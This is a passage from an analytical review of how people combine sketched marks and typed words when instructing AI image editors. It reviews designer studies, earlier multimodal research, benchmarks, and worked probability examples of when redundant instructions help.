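The benchmarks of drawn instructions leave out much of the problem that users face, because the researchers started with a known edit and chose marks to convey it clearly. Zhang and colleagues made the marks in their selection tasks by hand to make each task unambiguous, and they checked all their cases several times. Zhao and colleagues had people specify the area and the change, then produced marks from that information. Ren and colleagues used a fixed marking scheme. A high score therefore means that a model follows clear instructions, which is only part of giving users what they want.

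The effect can be large. Let c be the share of users' instructions that are clear, f the rate at which the model correctly carries out an instruction it has understood, and r the rate at which it picks the intended reading of an unclear one. If the model always understands clear instructions, the share of pictures that match the user's intent is:

matched = c × f + (1 − c) × r × f

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of instructions are clear, and that a model picks the right reading of an unclear instruction half the time and carries out 90% of the instructions it understands. It would score 90% on a benchmark made only of clear instructions, but only 72% of its pictures would match what users wanted. Perfect execution would raise that 72% to 80%. Choosing the right reading of unclear instructions 90% of the time would instead raise it to 86%, without changing the model's benchmark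 score.

VIBE's judge has a related limitation, since it receives the instruction but no separate record of what its writer wanted. The relighting task, for example, leaves unclear which way the light should travel. If the model and the judge both get the direction wrong in the same way, the edit passes, and if only the judge gets it wrong, a picture that matches the intent could fail.

To test intent directly, researchers would instead have to record what each person wanted before that person drew anything, let them mark the picture however they liked, and compare the result with the record. Demić and Čehovin Zajc's sketch searches came close, because each sketch started from a known photograph. Image editing is harder to test this way because people often change their minds after seeing a result.

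Existing tests don't measure how models handle ambiguous instructions. In the example of the desk with two lamps, "make the lamp bigger" and a lone upward arrow allow several edits. Someone preparing that example for VIBE would notice this and circle the left lamp or rewrite the request before any model saw it.

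## How people combine writing and drawing, and why they repeat themselves

Benchmark builders can fix an ambiguous instruction before giving it to any model. Users often try to do the same by labeling a sketch, adding a sentence to explain an arrow, or typing out something they have already drawn. Two studies of designers describe these habits and some of the reasons for them.

### Precautions against a system that drew nothing

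Park, Eiband and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompts*, asked seven designers from an international car company to instruct an imagined image editor. Each designer generated pictures with DALL-E 3, chose a favourite, and did six editing tasks on it: adding something, changing one element, revising a material, adjusting the layout, changing the whole picture, and making a change of their own choice. They could type, sketch on the picture, write on it by hand, or combine these methods. No model carried out the instructions, because the researchers didn't want slow replies or poor pictures to affect which methods the designers preferred.

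Although no system could misread their instructions during these tasks, the designers took the precaution of writing more clearly than they would have in their own notes, labeling their sketches and adding text to their arrows. One drew an arrow to show where sunlight should come from, then added a request to make the sun's direction follow the arrow. This designer would have used symbols alone if AI could interpret them correctly.

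The designers, then, took these precautions because they expected to be misread. They may have formed that expectation earlier, since all seven already used image generators, some daily and some less than once a month. Several doubted that AI could make sense of quick handwriting or rough sketches, and most also doubted that it would fully understand their typed descriptions.

The designers also knew that other people would see their work, which could equally explain the neat handwriting. The added sentences are better evidence. The designers were thinking aloud to an experimenter as they drew, so a human reader would hardly have needed a sentence about following the arrow.

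The seven designers' choice of method depended strongly on the task. For changes to the whole picture, such as removing a yellow tone, all seven preferred typing, and one of them also added annotations. For layout, all seven included annotations among their preferred methods. No designer preferred scribbles alone for any task, although one sketched a cake, a balloon and a cup without words. They mostly avoided relying on a sketch alone because it gave too little detail and they weren't sure the system would recognise it.

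### A catalogue of precautions

The designers' sample instructions contain several ways of guarding against a misreading:

| Precaution | Example | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name the thing drawn | "Dachshund" beside a rough sketch of a dog | The system doesn't recognise the sketch, or draws another breed |
| Name the operation | "Replace" or "switch" beside a circle or an arrow | The mark could stand for several edits |
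| Explain the mark | A typed request to apply the changes to the circle | The system doesn't know what the circle is for |
| Number the objects | "1" and "2" on two beer glasses, with a request to make 1 and 2 the same size | The system picks the wrong glasses |
| Use different colours | Blue on the parts of a car to brighten, green on the parts to darken | The system mixes up two requests |
| Write neatly | Clearer handwriting than in personal notes | The system misreads a word |
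| Sketch only simple things | A drawn hat, but a written request for a football team's logo | A poor drawing misleads the system |

Numbers identify objects more simply than words do. A "1" written on a glass is shorter than "the glass on the left, slightly behind the other one" and doesn't depend on a point of view. Colour works less well by itself. Blue doesn't suggest "brighter", so the designer who used blue and green also had to write down what each one meant.

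Each precaution also gives the system more to interpret. An editor might copy the "1" onto the finished glass, as editors sometimes do with circles, or take the blue as the colour the car should be. Extra marks also cover parts of the picture. The designers found overlapping notes disruptive, and some suggested a blank margin around the picture for written instructions. Park and colleagues said colour coding and numbering might reduce errors but didn't test either.

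One designer described a different precaution: adding detail in stages. The designer would first type a broad request, such as a floral pattern for a pair of trousers, then circle the pattern and write "smaller", and sketch the exact size only if that failed. This saves effort when the first request works, but it requires a system that redraws the picture at each stage, which the imagined editor did not do.

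### Thirty designers and a working prototype

Park and colleagues followed this in 2026 with a study of the prototype that translates marks into a sentence. The prototype's formative study seems to be the same one as in the earlier paper, since the number of designers, their experience with image generators and the session length all match. The two papers are therefore not fully independent, but the main experiment in the second had new participants and a system that produced pictures.

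The 30 participants were 17 professional designers and 13 design students, with between six months and 30 years of experience. Each used the prototype in three ways:

- *Text only*: brush over a region with the mouse and type a request.
- *Marks only*: draw and write on the picture with a pen tablet.
- *Combination*: use text, marks or both, as they wished.

The order of the conditions varied between participants. In each condition, they received a starting picture and a target picture and made seven edits to turn one into the other, with up to three retries for each edit. Afterwards, they spent about 15 minutes refining a picture of their own with every input available.

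Participants rated how well each method let them express the changes they wanted. To compare the ratings, the researchers used a Friedman test, which ranks the three conditions separately for each participant and measures how consistent the rankings are. The result was a chi-squared value of 29.04 (p < .001), so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Kendall's W converts this value to a scale from 0 to 1:

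W = χ² / (N × (k − 1)) = 29.04 / (30 × 2) = 0.48

N is the number of participants and k is the number of conditions. W would be 1 if all 30 participants had ranked the three methods in the same order, and 0 if the methods had all received the same average rank. A value of 0.48 indicates a clear shared preference but a fair amount of disagreement.

Combining text and marks scored highest overall and beat text alone on all six questions. Marks alone beat text on five, including those about small local edits, positions and sizes. On the sixth, a general question about expressing every change, the difference between marks and text was not quite statistically significant (p = .056).

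Combining writing with marks beat marks alone on the general question, on local edits and on how objects should look. It had no significant advantage for positions, sizes or copying an attribute from another object. This fits the idea that words help most when the intent is about appearance.

An inconsistency in the published table of these comparisons makes the finer distinctions less certain. For size, the table reports a Z value of −3.28 and a p value of .569 between marks and the combination, but a Z that far from zero normally corresponds to a p value of about .001. The researchers' conclusions match the p values.

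Participants also rated their workload and how well they expected each method to support editing in several steps:

| Rating | Text only | Marks only | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for step-by-step editing, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Success in expressing the intent | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Mental demand | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Effort | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Frustration | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

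High scores are better in the first two rows and low scores in the other three. Having both methods available lowered frustration and effort compared with marks alone, but it did not lower mental demand, perhaps because participants had to decide which method to use. One complained that "switching tools costs time and changes your mental model".

None of these ratings measures whether the system understood the participants. In the general question about expressing changes, the researchers told participants to focus on the input and ignore the resulting pictures. They gave similar advice in the question about success, and they began all three questions on step-by-step editing with "I expect". No independent judges rated the finished pictures, and the researchers used no other objective measure of success. The ratings are good evidence that designers felt better able to say what they meant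 with marks, and felt more comfortable still when they could add words, but weak evidence that the prototype interpreted instructions correctly more often.

### Where marks saved time

Changing an object's orientation took an average of 16.9 seconds with marks and 30.3 seconds with text. Marks were also significantly faster for resizing, moving and copying an attribute from another object. Times did not differ significantly for adding an object, changing a shape or adding a pattern, perhaps because participants spent longer sketching these and saved little time by not having to find the words.

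Timing started at the first keystroke or drawn stroke and ended when the participant submitted the request. It excluded the time people spent thinking before they began and waiting for the picture. If people worked out a whole sentence before typing, marks could save more time than measured.

The comparison varied both the kind of instruction and the input device. Text users had to brush over a region with a mouse and then move to the keyboard, while people using marks kept the pen in hand, so some of the 13-second difference may come from the mouse. Only 12 of the 30 participants normally used a stylus, which probably slowed down the marks and made the difference smaller. Having people draw with a mouse, or select a region with a pen before typing, would help separate these effects.

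Combining marks and text was not significantly slower than using marks alone on any of the four faster tasks, and Park and colleagues conclude that adding text did not increase completion times. That conclusion goes a little too far, because most participants in the combination condition drew without typing anything on these tasks, so the averages mainly compare drawing with drawing. To measure how much time an added sentence takes, the researchers would need to compare instructions with and without one.

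Other features of the study probably favoured marks. Participants had just practised all three methods, and a panel beside the picture showed example marks to copy. Every structured task fitted the prototype's fixed list of edits. Typed text and handwritten notes were supposed to be in English, and several participants who spoke other languages had trouble finding the right words. A first-time user of a commercial editor would have less help with marks and might be able to type in their own language.

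### What people chose when they had both

The logs from the combination condition show what each participant used on the first attempt at each task:

- For adding an object, 27 of the 30 used both text and marks.
- For adding a pattern, 18 used marks alone and 12 used both.
- For copying an attribute, changing orientation and moving an object, most used marks alone, usually arrows. Some added a short label.
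- For changing a shape, participants relied more on text, because they found it easier to name a familiar object such as a double-decker bus than to draw one.

When people add a new object, they can write what it is and draw where it goes. One participant would write "golden retriever" because the model can depict the dog better from its name than from the participant's sketch, but the participant still has to show where the dog should sit. An arrow from a chair to a window needs no label, because the picture already shows the chair.

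Habit also affected whether people used text or marks. People who drew a lot in their work tended to prefer marks, and people used to typing prompts tended to prefer text. One student combined text and marks on the first attempt at all seven tasks, while one professional designer did so only for the first two and used marks alone for the other five. In the 2025 study, the three designers who used image generators most often preferred typing more than the others did. One of them thought their preference might have been different with less experience.

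Most participants in the 2026 study first drew a quick sketch or an arrow to show the position, then added words for details or clarification. This order may encourage repetition, because people can see their drawing as they type and notice how easily someone might misinterpret it.

### Complementary and redundant use

Park and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining writing and drawing. In *complementary use*, the words and marks express different parts of the intent, as when a participant sketches the outline of a vase and types "blue glass". In *redundant use*, they express the same part. A participant who draws an arrow from a chair to the window and types "move the chair to the window" is being at least partly redundant.

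Participants gave similar reasons for repeating themselves. One added both writing and drawing "to make sure it's understood". Another always thought "it couldn't be worse if I write something to specify it". Neither described a particular misreading they wanted to prevent. They were generally unsure whether they would be understood, and repeating themselves was an easy precaution.

Words are redundant if a reader who understood every mark perfectly would lose nothing without them. The same test applies to the drawing, and the result can differ. In the chair example, this reader could do without the words, but would lose the exact destination without the arrow.

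Many real instructions are partly complementary and partly redundant. Four examples from the 2025 study can be divided roughly as follows:

| Instruction | Only in the words | In both | Only in the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rough dog, labelled "dachshund" | The breed | It is an animal of roughly this shape | Size, position and the way it faces |
| A larger lamp drawn over the old one, with "Make the lamp bigger, as I drew it" | The drawing shows the size to reach | The lamp should grow | How much it should grow |
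| Two numbered glasses, with a request to make 1 and 2 the same size | The edit | The numbers | Which glasses |
| An arrow for sunlight, with a request to follow it | The sun is what should change | A direction matters | Which direction |

The lamp instruction is similar to the earlier example of the desk with two lamps, but it is much harder to misread, because nothing in the earlier example explains the arrow. The designer in the 2025 study drew the lamp itself and added "as I drew it". These words indicate that the system should treat the drawing as a picture of the result, and add no detail about the lamp.

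Words like these are the best available clue to what a mark means, but they are easy to mistake for repetition, and a system designer might remove them as redundant. In the sunlight example, the request to follow the arrow adds almost no detail about the light, but it rules out the possibility that the user wants an arrow in the picture.

Park and colleagues do not report how many of the combined instructions were complementary and how many were redundant. Their logs record whether someone typed, drew or did both, and the evidence for repetition comes mainly from what people said. The 27 people who typed and drew to add an object may have repeated very little, since a sketch and a name usually carry different information. The researchers say that some people added labels to arrows "for precision or reassurance". Repetition is more likely in those labels, but no published count shows how common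 it was.

### The older finding that people rarely repeat themselves

Research on combining speech with a pen suggests the opposite. *Ten Myths of Multimodal Interaction* (Oviatt, 1999) reports that people typically spoke the subject, verb and object of a command and used the pen for the location. Even when they were correcting the system's errors and had good reason to be emphatic, they expressed the same information in speech and pen less than 1% of the time. Oviatt described as a myth the idea that the two would carry much the same content, which engineers building such systems in the 1990s often assumed would let a program check one against the other.

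Much of the evidence came from an experiment in *Integration and Synchronization of Input Modes during Multimodal Human-Computer Interaction* (Oviatt, DeAngeli and Kuhn, 1997). In it, 18 people chose houses for clients and updated a city map by speaking, writing on the screen or both. They gave 871 commands and combined speech and pen in 167 of them, or 19%.

The commands they gave with both pen and speech were mostly spatial, and 86% involved adding, moving or modifying things on the map or measuring distances. In a typical one, a person drew a line at the edge of a lake and said "Add dock here". People gave the location with the pen in every combined command and repeated it in speech, less precisely, in only 2%.

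Like the designers in 2026, the map users used the pen for spatial information and words for the kind of thing they wanted, and they tended to draw first. Oviatt found that when they gave speech and pen input one after the other, the pen came first 99% of the time. The two groups worked nearly three decades apart and with very different systems, which suggests that people split the information this way because of what drawing and language are good at, not because of any particular interface.

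The findings on repetition are harder to compare. The 2% figure covers only locations. Oviatt and colleagues noted that a rectangle drawn for a shopping centre partly duplicates the spoken name, and that a spoken "here" partly duplicates the mark it refers to. They still described the two methods as complementary. By that standard, the label "dachshund" on a sketch of a dog would also be complementary. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from how each group of researchers defined redundancy.

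### Why users of image models might repeat more

The map users also had much less reason to worry. The researchers told them that the system was well developed and tested, that it would handle most of their input, and that they could re-enter anything that failed. In fact, a hidden assistant interpreted the commands, so the "system" could read a hurried mark about as well as a person can. It replied in less than a second on average and made clear what it had done.

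Users of an image editor have none of these assurances. They haven't been told that the system will interpret an arrow correctly, and many have seen it misinterpret a sentence. They wait longer for a reply and may not be able to tell whether the system misread the instruction or drew the result badly. A failed edit can also damage parts of the picture that were fine before.

The waiting time alone can make repetition worthwhile. Suppose that repeating something takes k seconds, that a wrong result costs C seconds, and that the user expects the repetition to lower the chance of a wrong result by d. Repeating saves time on average when:

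d × C > k

In an invented example, adding a phrase takes 5 seconds and giving an instruction again after a failure takes 15 seconds. On the map, where a reply took about 1 second, a failure would waste 16 seconds, so the phrase would save time on average only if it lowered the chance of failure by more than 31 percentage points. When the 2026 prototype added an object, a reply took about 45 seconds. A failure would then waste 60 seconds, and a reduction of just over 8 points would be enough, so even a user with little doubt about the system could find the phrase worth adding.

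This calculation uses the reduction the user expects, and that expectation may be wrong. People can sensibly repeat themselves, given what they know, even if the extra words don't help the model.

The effort of repeating probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Speaking while drawing is easier than putting down a pen and typing, so if effort were the main reason, the map users should have repeated themselves more often. They seem to have done so less often, which fits the idea that people repeat themselves because they expect an instruction to fail.

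People also repeat themselves to other people. *Multimodal redundancy across handwriting and speech during computer mediated human-human interactions* (2007) found that speakers often say aloud the words they write in view of others. The study covered whiteboard presentations, a brainstorming meeting and conversations about photographs. The repeated words tended to be specific to the topic, and the researchers argue that they were especially important for following the discussion.

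A presenter who writes an abbreviation on a whiteboard while saying the full phrase helps the audience understand it for the rest of the talk. Similarly, a label on a rough sketch shows an image model what a shape with no agreed meaning stands for. A road on a city map needs less explanation, which could be another reason why the map users repeated themselves so little, although nobody has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of task.

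### A sensible precaution or a sign of poor feedback

Park and colleagues describe redundancy as a useful way for people to cope with uncertainty and a possible sign that a system gives too little feedback. They recommend that interfaces accept repetition as a legitimate way to confirm an instruction, but also show users how the system has interpreted their input so that they need to repeat themselves less.

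There is a strong case that users of this prototype repeated themselves because they couldn't check how the model had read their instructions. The prototype had a panel of example marks and a history of earlier pictures, but the researchers describe nothing that showed users the sentence the vision-language model had written from their marks. The first feedback on an arrow was a finished picture, so all users could do beforehand was make the instruction as hard to misread as possible. The designer in the 2025 study would have used symbols alone if AI could interpret them, which suggests that the repetition was unwanted work.

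But better feedback would not remove every reason to repeat. A preview of how the model has read an instruction helps only after the user has given it, and a user who is confident that an extra word will prevent an error may still prefer to write it at the start. Presenters at a whiteboard also repeat themselves, even though they can see their listeners' faces and answer questions.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing half the users how the system had interpreted their marks before it drew anything, then counting how often each group repeated itself over a long session. If repetition nearly disappeared with the preview, most of it was a response to poor feedback. Neither study of designers made this comparison. The 2025 study had no system to give feedback, and the 2026 prototype gave everyone the same amount.

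Repeating a drawn instruction in words, even as a precaution, assumes that the two agree, which the designers had no way to check. The participant who thought that an extra sentence couldn't make things worse was making this assumption. "Move the chair to the window" agrees with an arrow that ends at the window, but if the arrow stops a metre short, the system has to treat either the drawing or the sentence as imprecise.

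## When saying the same thing twice helps the system

A second version of an instruction gives the system more evidence about what the user wants. How useful that evidence is depends on how the system handles apparent conflicts between the two versions.

### Two signals and four readings

In the earlier example of the desk with two lamps, the user might want the left lamp enlarged. Before the system processes the instruction, it treats four edits as equally likely: enlarging the left lamp, stretching it, moving it up, or enlarging the right lamp. The user expresses the whole edit twice, once in typed words and once with a mark. Taken alone, each signal suggests the right reading with probability 0.7 and each of the three wrong readings with probability 0.1. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that a fault in one signal doesn't make a fault in the other more likely.

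The signals agree when both suggest the right reading or both suggest the same wrong one:

P(agree) = 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52

When they agree, the shared reading is very probably right:

P(right | agree) = 0.49 / 0.52 = 0.94

They disagree in the other 48% of cases. Exactly one signal is right in 42% of all cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and in the remaining 6% they suggest two different wrong readings. A system that can't ask has to pick one of the two, and it will be right in half of the 42%:

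accuracy when guessing = 0.49 + 0.42 / 2 = 0.70

One signal alone would have given the same 0.70. The system now knows when to doubt its reading, but it has no better way of choosing one. If it asks the user whenever the signals disagree, and the answer settles the matter, the result is very different:

accuracy when asking = 0.49 + 0.48 = 0.97

In the remaining 3% of cases, both signals point to the same wrong edit, so the system never asks. It does ask about almost half of all instructions, but repetition makes those questions more useful. A system with only one signal that asked equally often, but at random, would be right 84% of the time (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.7). The question also has to allow a third answer. If the user can only choose between the two suggested readings, the 6% of cases where both are wrong stay wrong, and accuracy is 91%.

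Under these assumptions, a user's extra phrase lowers the chance of a wrong picture only if the system can ask the user for clarification.

### Shared faults and unequal signals

Real signals are seldom independent. Suppose that in some share of cases the second signal copies the first, so when the first is misleading, the second is too.

| How often the second signal copies the first | Signals agree | Shared reading is right | Accuracy when guessing | Accuracy when asking |
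|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52% | 94% | 70% | 97% |
| Half the time | 76% | 78% | 70% | 84% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

As copying increases, agreement becomes more common but less informative. With complete copying, the system never asks and is only as accurate as it would be with one signal.

Copying can easily happen inside the system. A vision-language model that receives a sentence and an arrow together may interpret the arrow in light of the sentence, and an ambiguous arrow will then seem to confirm whatever the words suggested. In Park and colleagues' prototype, GPT-4o received both at once. To detect a disagreement, a system would have to read the words and the mark separately and compare the results, which nothing in the prototype's published design does.

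Signals also differ in quality. If the words still suggest the right reading with probability 0.7, but the mark suggests it with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.2, both are right in 28% of cases and exactly one is right in another 54%. A system that gives them equal weight and guesses when they disagree is right with probability 0.28 + 0.54 / 2 = 0.55, which is worse than the 0.70 the user would get by typing the words and drawing nothing. Given the information that the mark is weaker, the system can follow the words whenever the two differ and get back to 0.70. This loss is a realistic worry for editors with little training on marks, which do far better with typed descriptions.

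There is one situation in which repetition helps a system that can't ask. Suppose that each signal is clear half the time, when it is right with probability 0.95, and vague half the time, when it is right with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.7. But with two signals, at least one is clear in three quarters of cases, and a system that can recognise the clear one and follow it will be right more often:

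0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.825

Giving an instruction in both words and marks helps most when the user's words and marks tend to be vague on different occasions and the system can tell which to trust.

### Why extra words help people

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed maxims that people expect one another to follow in conversation. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. People frequently give more. When only one pin in a group is small, "the small pin" is enough to identify it, yet speakers often call it "the small blue pin".

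Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, argue that redundant words are less wasteful than they look, because words don't fit objects perfectly. People may disagree about whether a pin is small, but rarely about whether it is blue. In one of the paper's examples, the fit is set at 0.8 for size words and 0.99 for colour words, and a listener picks from a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin. Adding the more reliable colour word to "small" raises the probability that the listener picks the small blue pin from 0.48 to 0.50. Adding the less reliable size word to "red" lowers the probability of picking the big red pin from 0.57 to 0.52.

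The second result depends on a step missing from the formula printed for this listener. The published numbers match a listener that first applies an exponential function to each word's fit. With the formula as printed, "small blue" helps much more, raising the probability from 0.67 to 0.80, and "big red" also helps very slightly, from 0.980 to 0.988. A reliable extra word helps in both versions, but whether an unreliable one does harm depends on how the listener weighs it, just as the weak mark in the lamp example harmed only the system that gave it as much weight as the words.

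Degen and colleagues then ran an online game in which one player typed a message to help another pick out an object. In 2,076 messages, players mentioned an unnecessary colour far more often than an unnecessary size, and they did so more when the objects varied more. The model fitted these choices closely. The experiment measured what speakers do. For evidence that listeners benefit, the researchers rely on earlier studies, some of which found that extra description makes the intended object easier to identify.

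In image editing, the idea suggests repeating the part of an instruction that is least reliable in its first form. "Left" can mean the viewer's left or an object's own left, so it helps to circle the left lamp as well. Typing "slightly taller" adds little when the user has already traced the lamp's exact intended height, because the words are much less precise than the drawing.

### Testing repetition with removal notes

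A direct test would start with an instruction that already contains the whole intent, repeat part of it in the other medium, and give both versions to the same model. The closest published experiment, from Zhao and colleagues' work on VibeEdit, compared four ways of marking an object for removal: a circle and a cross, a circle and a scrawl over the object, and each of these combinations with a handwritten "remove it".

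| Mark inside the circle | Score without the note (%) | Score with the note (%) | Background similarity without the note (dB) | Background similarity with the note (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 58.4 | 78.9 | 27.0 | 30.8 |
| Scrawl | 55.4 | 81.4 | 27.6 | 36.1 |

The researchers trained a separate model for each design, using the same removal data and no other kind of edit. Even without the note, a circled cross or scrawl could therefore only mean removal. Adding "Remove it" repeated that instruction, so the comparison tests whether repetition helps. Versions with the note still scored 20.5 points higher for the cross and 26 points higher for the scrawl.

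VibeEdit's new examples only taught it to remove things, yet it still benefits from the word "remove". One likely reason is that it starts from Qwen-Image-Edit, which had already learned to carry out written requests. A note lets the new model use that existing skill, while the meaning of a cross has to be learned from the new examples. If this explanation is right, the repetition helps because the model understands writing much better than crosses.

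Fewer misreadings probably explain only part of the rise. The judge answers ten questions about each removal, and only three are about whether the object was removed cleanly. The others are about the rest of the picture and the quality of the repair, and an untouched photograph could pass most of them. The large gains in background similarity also suggest that the edits were neater.

Because the two models were trained separately, the experiment shows only that a model trained with the redundant note ends up better than one trained without it. It doesn't show what happens when a user adds "remove it" to a cross for an existing model, or leaves the note out for a model that was always given it in training. Giving one trained model both kinds of instruction would answer that and take little effort.

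Zhang and colleagues did change the instruction while keeping the model the same, though they show only two examples. In one, Nano Banana Pro had to replace the blanket on the left armrest of a leather sofa with a solid blue one and leave a second blanket alone. It failed with only a detailed typed description, and also with a red mark and a short request to replace the marked region with a blue blanket. It succeeded with both the mark and the detailed description.

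The two comparisons in this example test different things. Adding the mark to the detailed description only repeated a location the words already contained, and it turned a failure into a success. Adding the detailed description to the mark and the short request was partly complementary. It repeated the location, but it also added the instruction to leave the other blanket alone, which no mark had conveyed.

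In the other example, Seedream 4.5 had to remove a small lipstick-shaped object from a dressing table. A typed description of the object and its position didn't work, but a red mark with "Remove the object in the red marked region" did. This is complementary use, in which the words give the operation and the mark gives the target. The mark replaced the description instead of reinforcing it, so the user did better by saying less in words.

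Both cases are examples the researchers picked from a large set of results. The same model can also produce different pictures from the same request, so one failure and one success may partly be luck. The cases show that repetition can help, but not how often.

### Words and sketches that carry different things

Most of the other evidence comes from instructions whose parts are designed to give different information. Suppose the system has a 0.9 probability of understanding from the words what to do to a lamp, but has to guess which of two lamps the user means. It gets both right 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). If the user also draws a circle that identifies the correct lamp with probability 0.9, that rises to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and the system doesn't have to ask anything. We should therefore expect a large benefit from complementary input, and that benefit is not evidence that repetition works.

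*SI-Edit* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how written instructions and sketches can each be ambiguous alone. "Bend the stem into a smooth S-shape" doesn't specify the curve, while a sketched curve without words might mean that the user wants to move the object or to copy it. The paper's image editor accepts both. It followed the drawn lines more closely than three editors built for sketches, and people judged its edits more accurate in 83 to 93% of comparisons. But the rival editors were different models with different training, and the researchers didn't test their own editor with the sketch or the instruction removed, so the results don't show that combining the two caused its lead.

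Ye and colleagues also put a marker before every typed instruction, with a starting value taken from the phrase "follow the sketch lines". It works much like a designer adding "as I drew it". Moving the marker to the end of the instruction made the results match the written instruction less well but had little effect on how well they matched the sketch. Every version included the marker in some form, so how much it helps overall is unknown.

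A cleaner comparison comes from Ji, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ScribbleEdit: Synthetic Data for Image Editing with Scribbles and Text*. This is a different project from the benchmark of the same name by Ren and colleagues. Ji and colleagues took photographs of single objects, erased the object with software, and asked models to put it back. The scribble was a person's drawing of the object, and a vision-language model wrote the typed instruction. During training, the researchers occasionally left out one of the two inputs, which let them test the same trained model with text, with a scribble, and with both. These are the results for the open model BAGEL:

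| Input | Pixel error around the object | Similarity of content to the original photograph | Distance from real photographs (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 59.8 | 0.81 | 57.0 |
| Scribble | 56.8 | 0.86 | 40.5 |
| Both | 55.8 | 0.88 | 33.4 |

Lower values are better in the first and last columns. FID compares the statistics of a whole set of generated pictures with those of real ones.

Using the scribble and the written instructions together gave the best results on every measure, but most of the gains over the scribble alone were small. The researchers describe the inputs as complementary, with the scribble giving the object's shape and place and the words giving its kind, colour and style. But the inputs overlap, because the written instructions were also supposed to include the object's location, and a recognisable drawing of a dog already shows what kind of object to add. The scores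 therefore can't separate the effect of repeating information from the effect of adding it.

A second model, based on ControlNet, hardly used the scribble when it also had text. Its FID was 28.9 with text alone and 28.5 with both, and its pixel error around the object didn't change.

### A sketch helped when the words left most to do

A study of charts provides some evidence about when adding a drawing to text helps. In *AnnoSketch* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 60 people were given captioned charts and asked to draw highlights that would help a reader understand each caption. Gemini 3.1 Flash then produced two annotated charts, one from the chart and caption alone and one that also used the person's sketch. The participants rated both out of 7 and chose the more helpful one, without being told which was which.

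The study varied both the chart and the caption. Charts were either simple or crowded with several series, and captions described either a statistic, such as the highest value, or a broad pattern, such as a trend with exceptions.

| Chart and caption | Caption alone | Caption and sketch | Preferred the version with the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chart, statistic | 5.80 | 5.78 | 40.0% |
| Simple chart, broad pattern | 5.63 | 5.53 | 46.7% |
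| Complex chart, statistic | 5.30 | 5.37 | 50.0% |
| Complex chart, broad pattern | 4.56 | 5.57 | 65.8% |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. Ratings without a sketch fell as the task became harder, but ratings with one were about the same in all four conditions. The sketch apparently made up for what the model couldn't work out from the caption. When the caption was enough, the sketch made no measurable improvement, though a small effect could have gone undetected because the two simple conditions had only 60 comparisons each.

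Participants may have liked one of the results because they recognised their own drawing in it. But if that were the main reason, they should have preferred the sketched version in every condition.

In a second study, Oh and colleagues examined whether sketches repeated their captions, using 1,600 new sketches for complex charts with captions about broad patterns. Of these, 52.2% covered everything in the caption, 43.4% covered part of it, and 32.7% added something the caption didn't contain, usually a value or pattern visible in the chart. Even a sketch that covers the caption exactly shows which bars or lines the words refer to. By a strict test this is redundant, because a perfect chart reader could find them without help, but it gives new information to a model that has trouble finding them.

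That may be the best way to understand the VibeEdit result too. A cue that would be redundant for a perfect reader can still help an actual model. The worse a model is at reading one form of an instruction, the more a second form can help, provided the model reads the second form better.

The chart experiment is limited evidence about photographs. It tested only one model, which explained a chart rather than changing a scene, and people rated how helpful the result was, not how well it matched an edit they had in mind.

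### Clutter

Repeating an instruction in writing on the photograph adds to the clutter that bothered designers in the first of Park and colleagues' studies. Repeating it in a text box avoids this because the text doesn't cover any of the image.

The removal experiment suggests that a short note is harmless for a model trained to expect it. The designs with "remove it" put more ink on the picture, but the background came out closer to the original. With the scrawl, the 8.5-decibel rise means the squared error fell to about a seventh. A model without that training might copy the note into the result.

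Sketches also did not clearly make the finished charts more cluttered. In Oh and colleagues' study, clutter was a reason for rejecting 5.9% of the losing charts made with a sketch and 7.9% of those made without one.

### Contradiction

Repeating an instruction gives the user another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the user traces a lamp twice the height of the old one and types "make it a little bigger". Either instruction alone would have produced a definite result, but given both, the system has to work out whether the drawing or the wording was careless.

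Ji and colleagues checked fifty of their test cases and found that 16% of the scribbles and 34% of the written instructions were unclear or wrong. If those faults were unrelated, about 45% of the pairs would have had at least one (1 − 0.84 × 0.66). A model wrote the instructions, so people describing their own intent may do better. Even when the scribble and the text were both good, BAGEL followed the scribble adequately in 82% of cases and the text in only 57%, often drawing the wrong object or the right one in the wrong colour. A system can follow one signal more closely than the other without anyone having decided that it should.

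A drawing can also lead a model to depart from a correct written instruction. Inaccuracy accounted for 11.8% of participants' rejections of charts made with a sketch and 5.8% of their rejections of charts made without one. Some charts made with a sketch also altered the original chart, a fault the researchers didn't record in charts made without one. They didn't trace these errors to particular sketches, so the cause is uncertain.

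A sensible way to settle a conflict is to take position and size from the drawing, and the kind of object and the operation from the words, since each medium conveys those things best. This would keep the traced height and treat "a little" as loose wording. It would fail users who know they draw badly and rely on their words to correct the drawing's position or size.

### Repetition read as a second request

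People rarely repeat themselves in the same words. Someone who draws curling lines on a pillow may call the pattern "swirly", while a model labels the drawing "wavy". The merging rule in Park and colleagues' system prompt covers a nearly identical case, in which a request for a wavy pattern on the pillow is followed by "The pattern is swirly."

That instruction could mean three things. The user may want a single pattern and have described it twice, may want waves that also swirl, or may have drawn the lines carelessly and typed "swirly" to correct them. The merging rule always treats the typed word as an added detail, which is right only in the second case. It doesn't check whether the two descriptions mean the same thing, or decide which should take priority if they conflict. The image model may then draw waves, swirls or a mixture, and the user can't tell from the finished pillow that the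 problem began with the merging.

One reason such a rule seems natural is Grice's maxim that people should say no more than they need to. Listeners who expect this will look for a separate purpose in any extra word. That works well between people who follow the maxim, but badly for users who repeat themselves to make sure they are understood.

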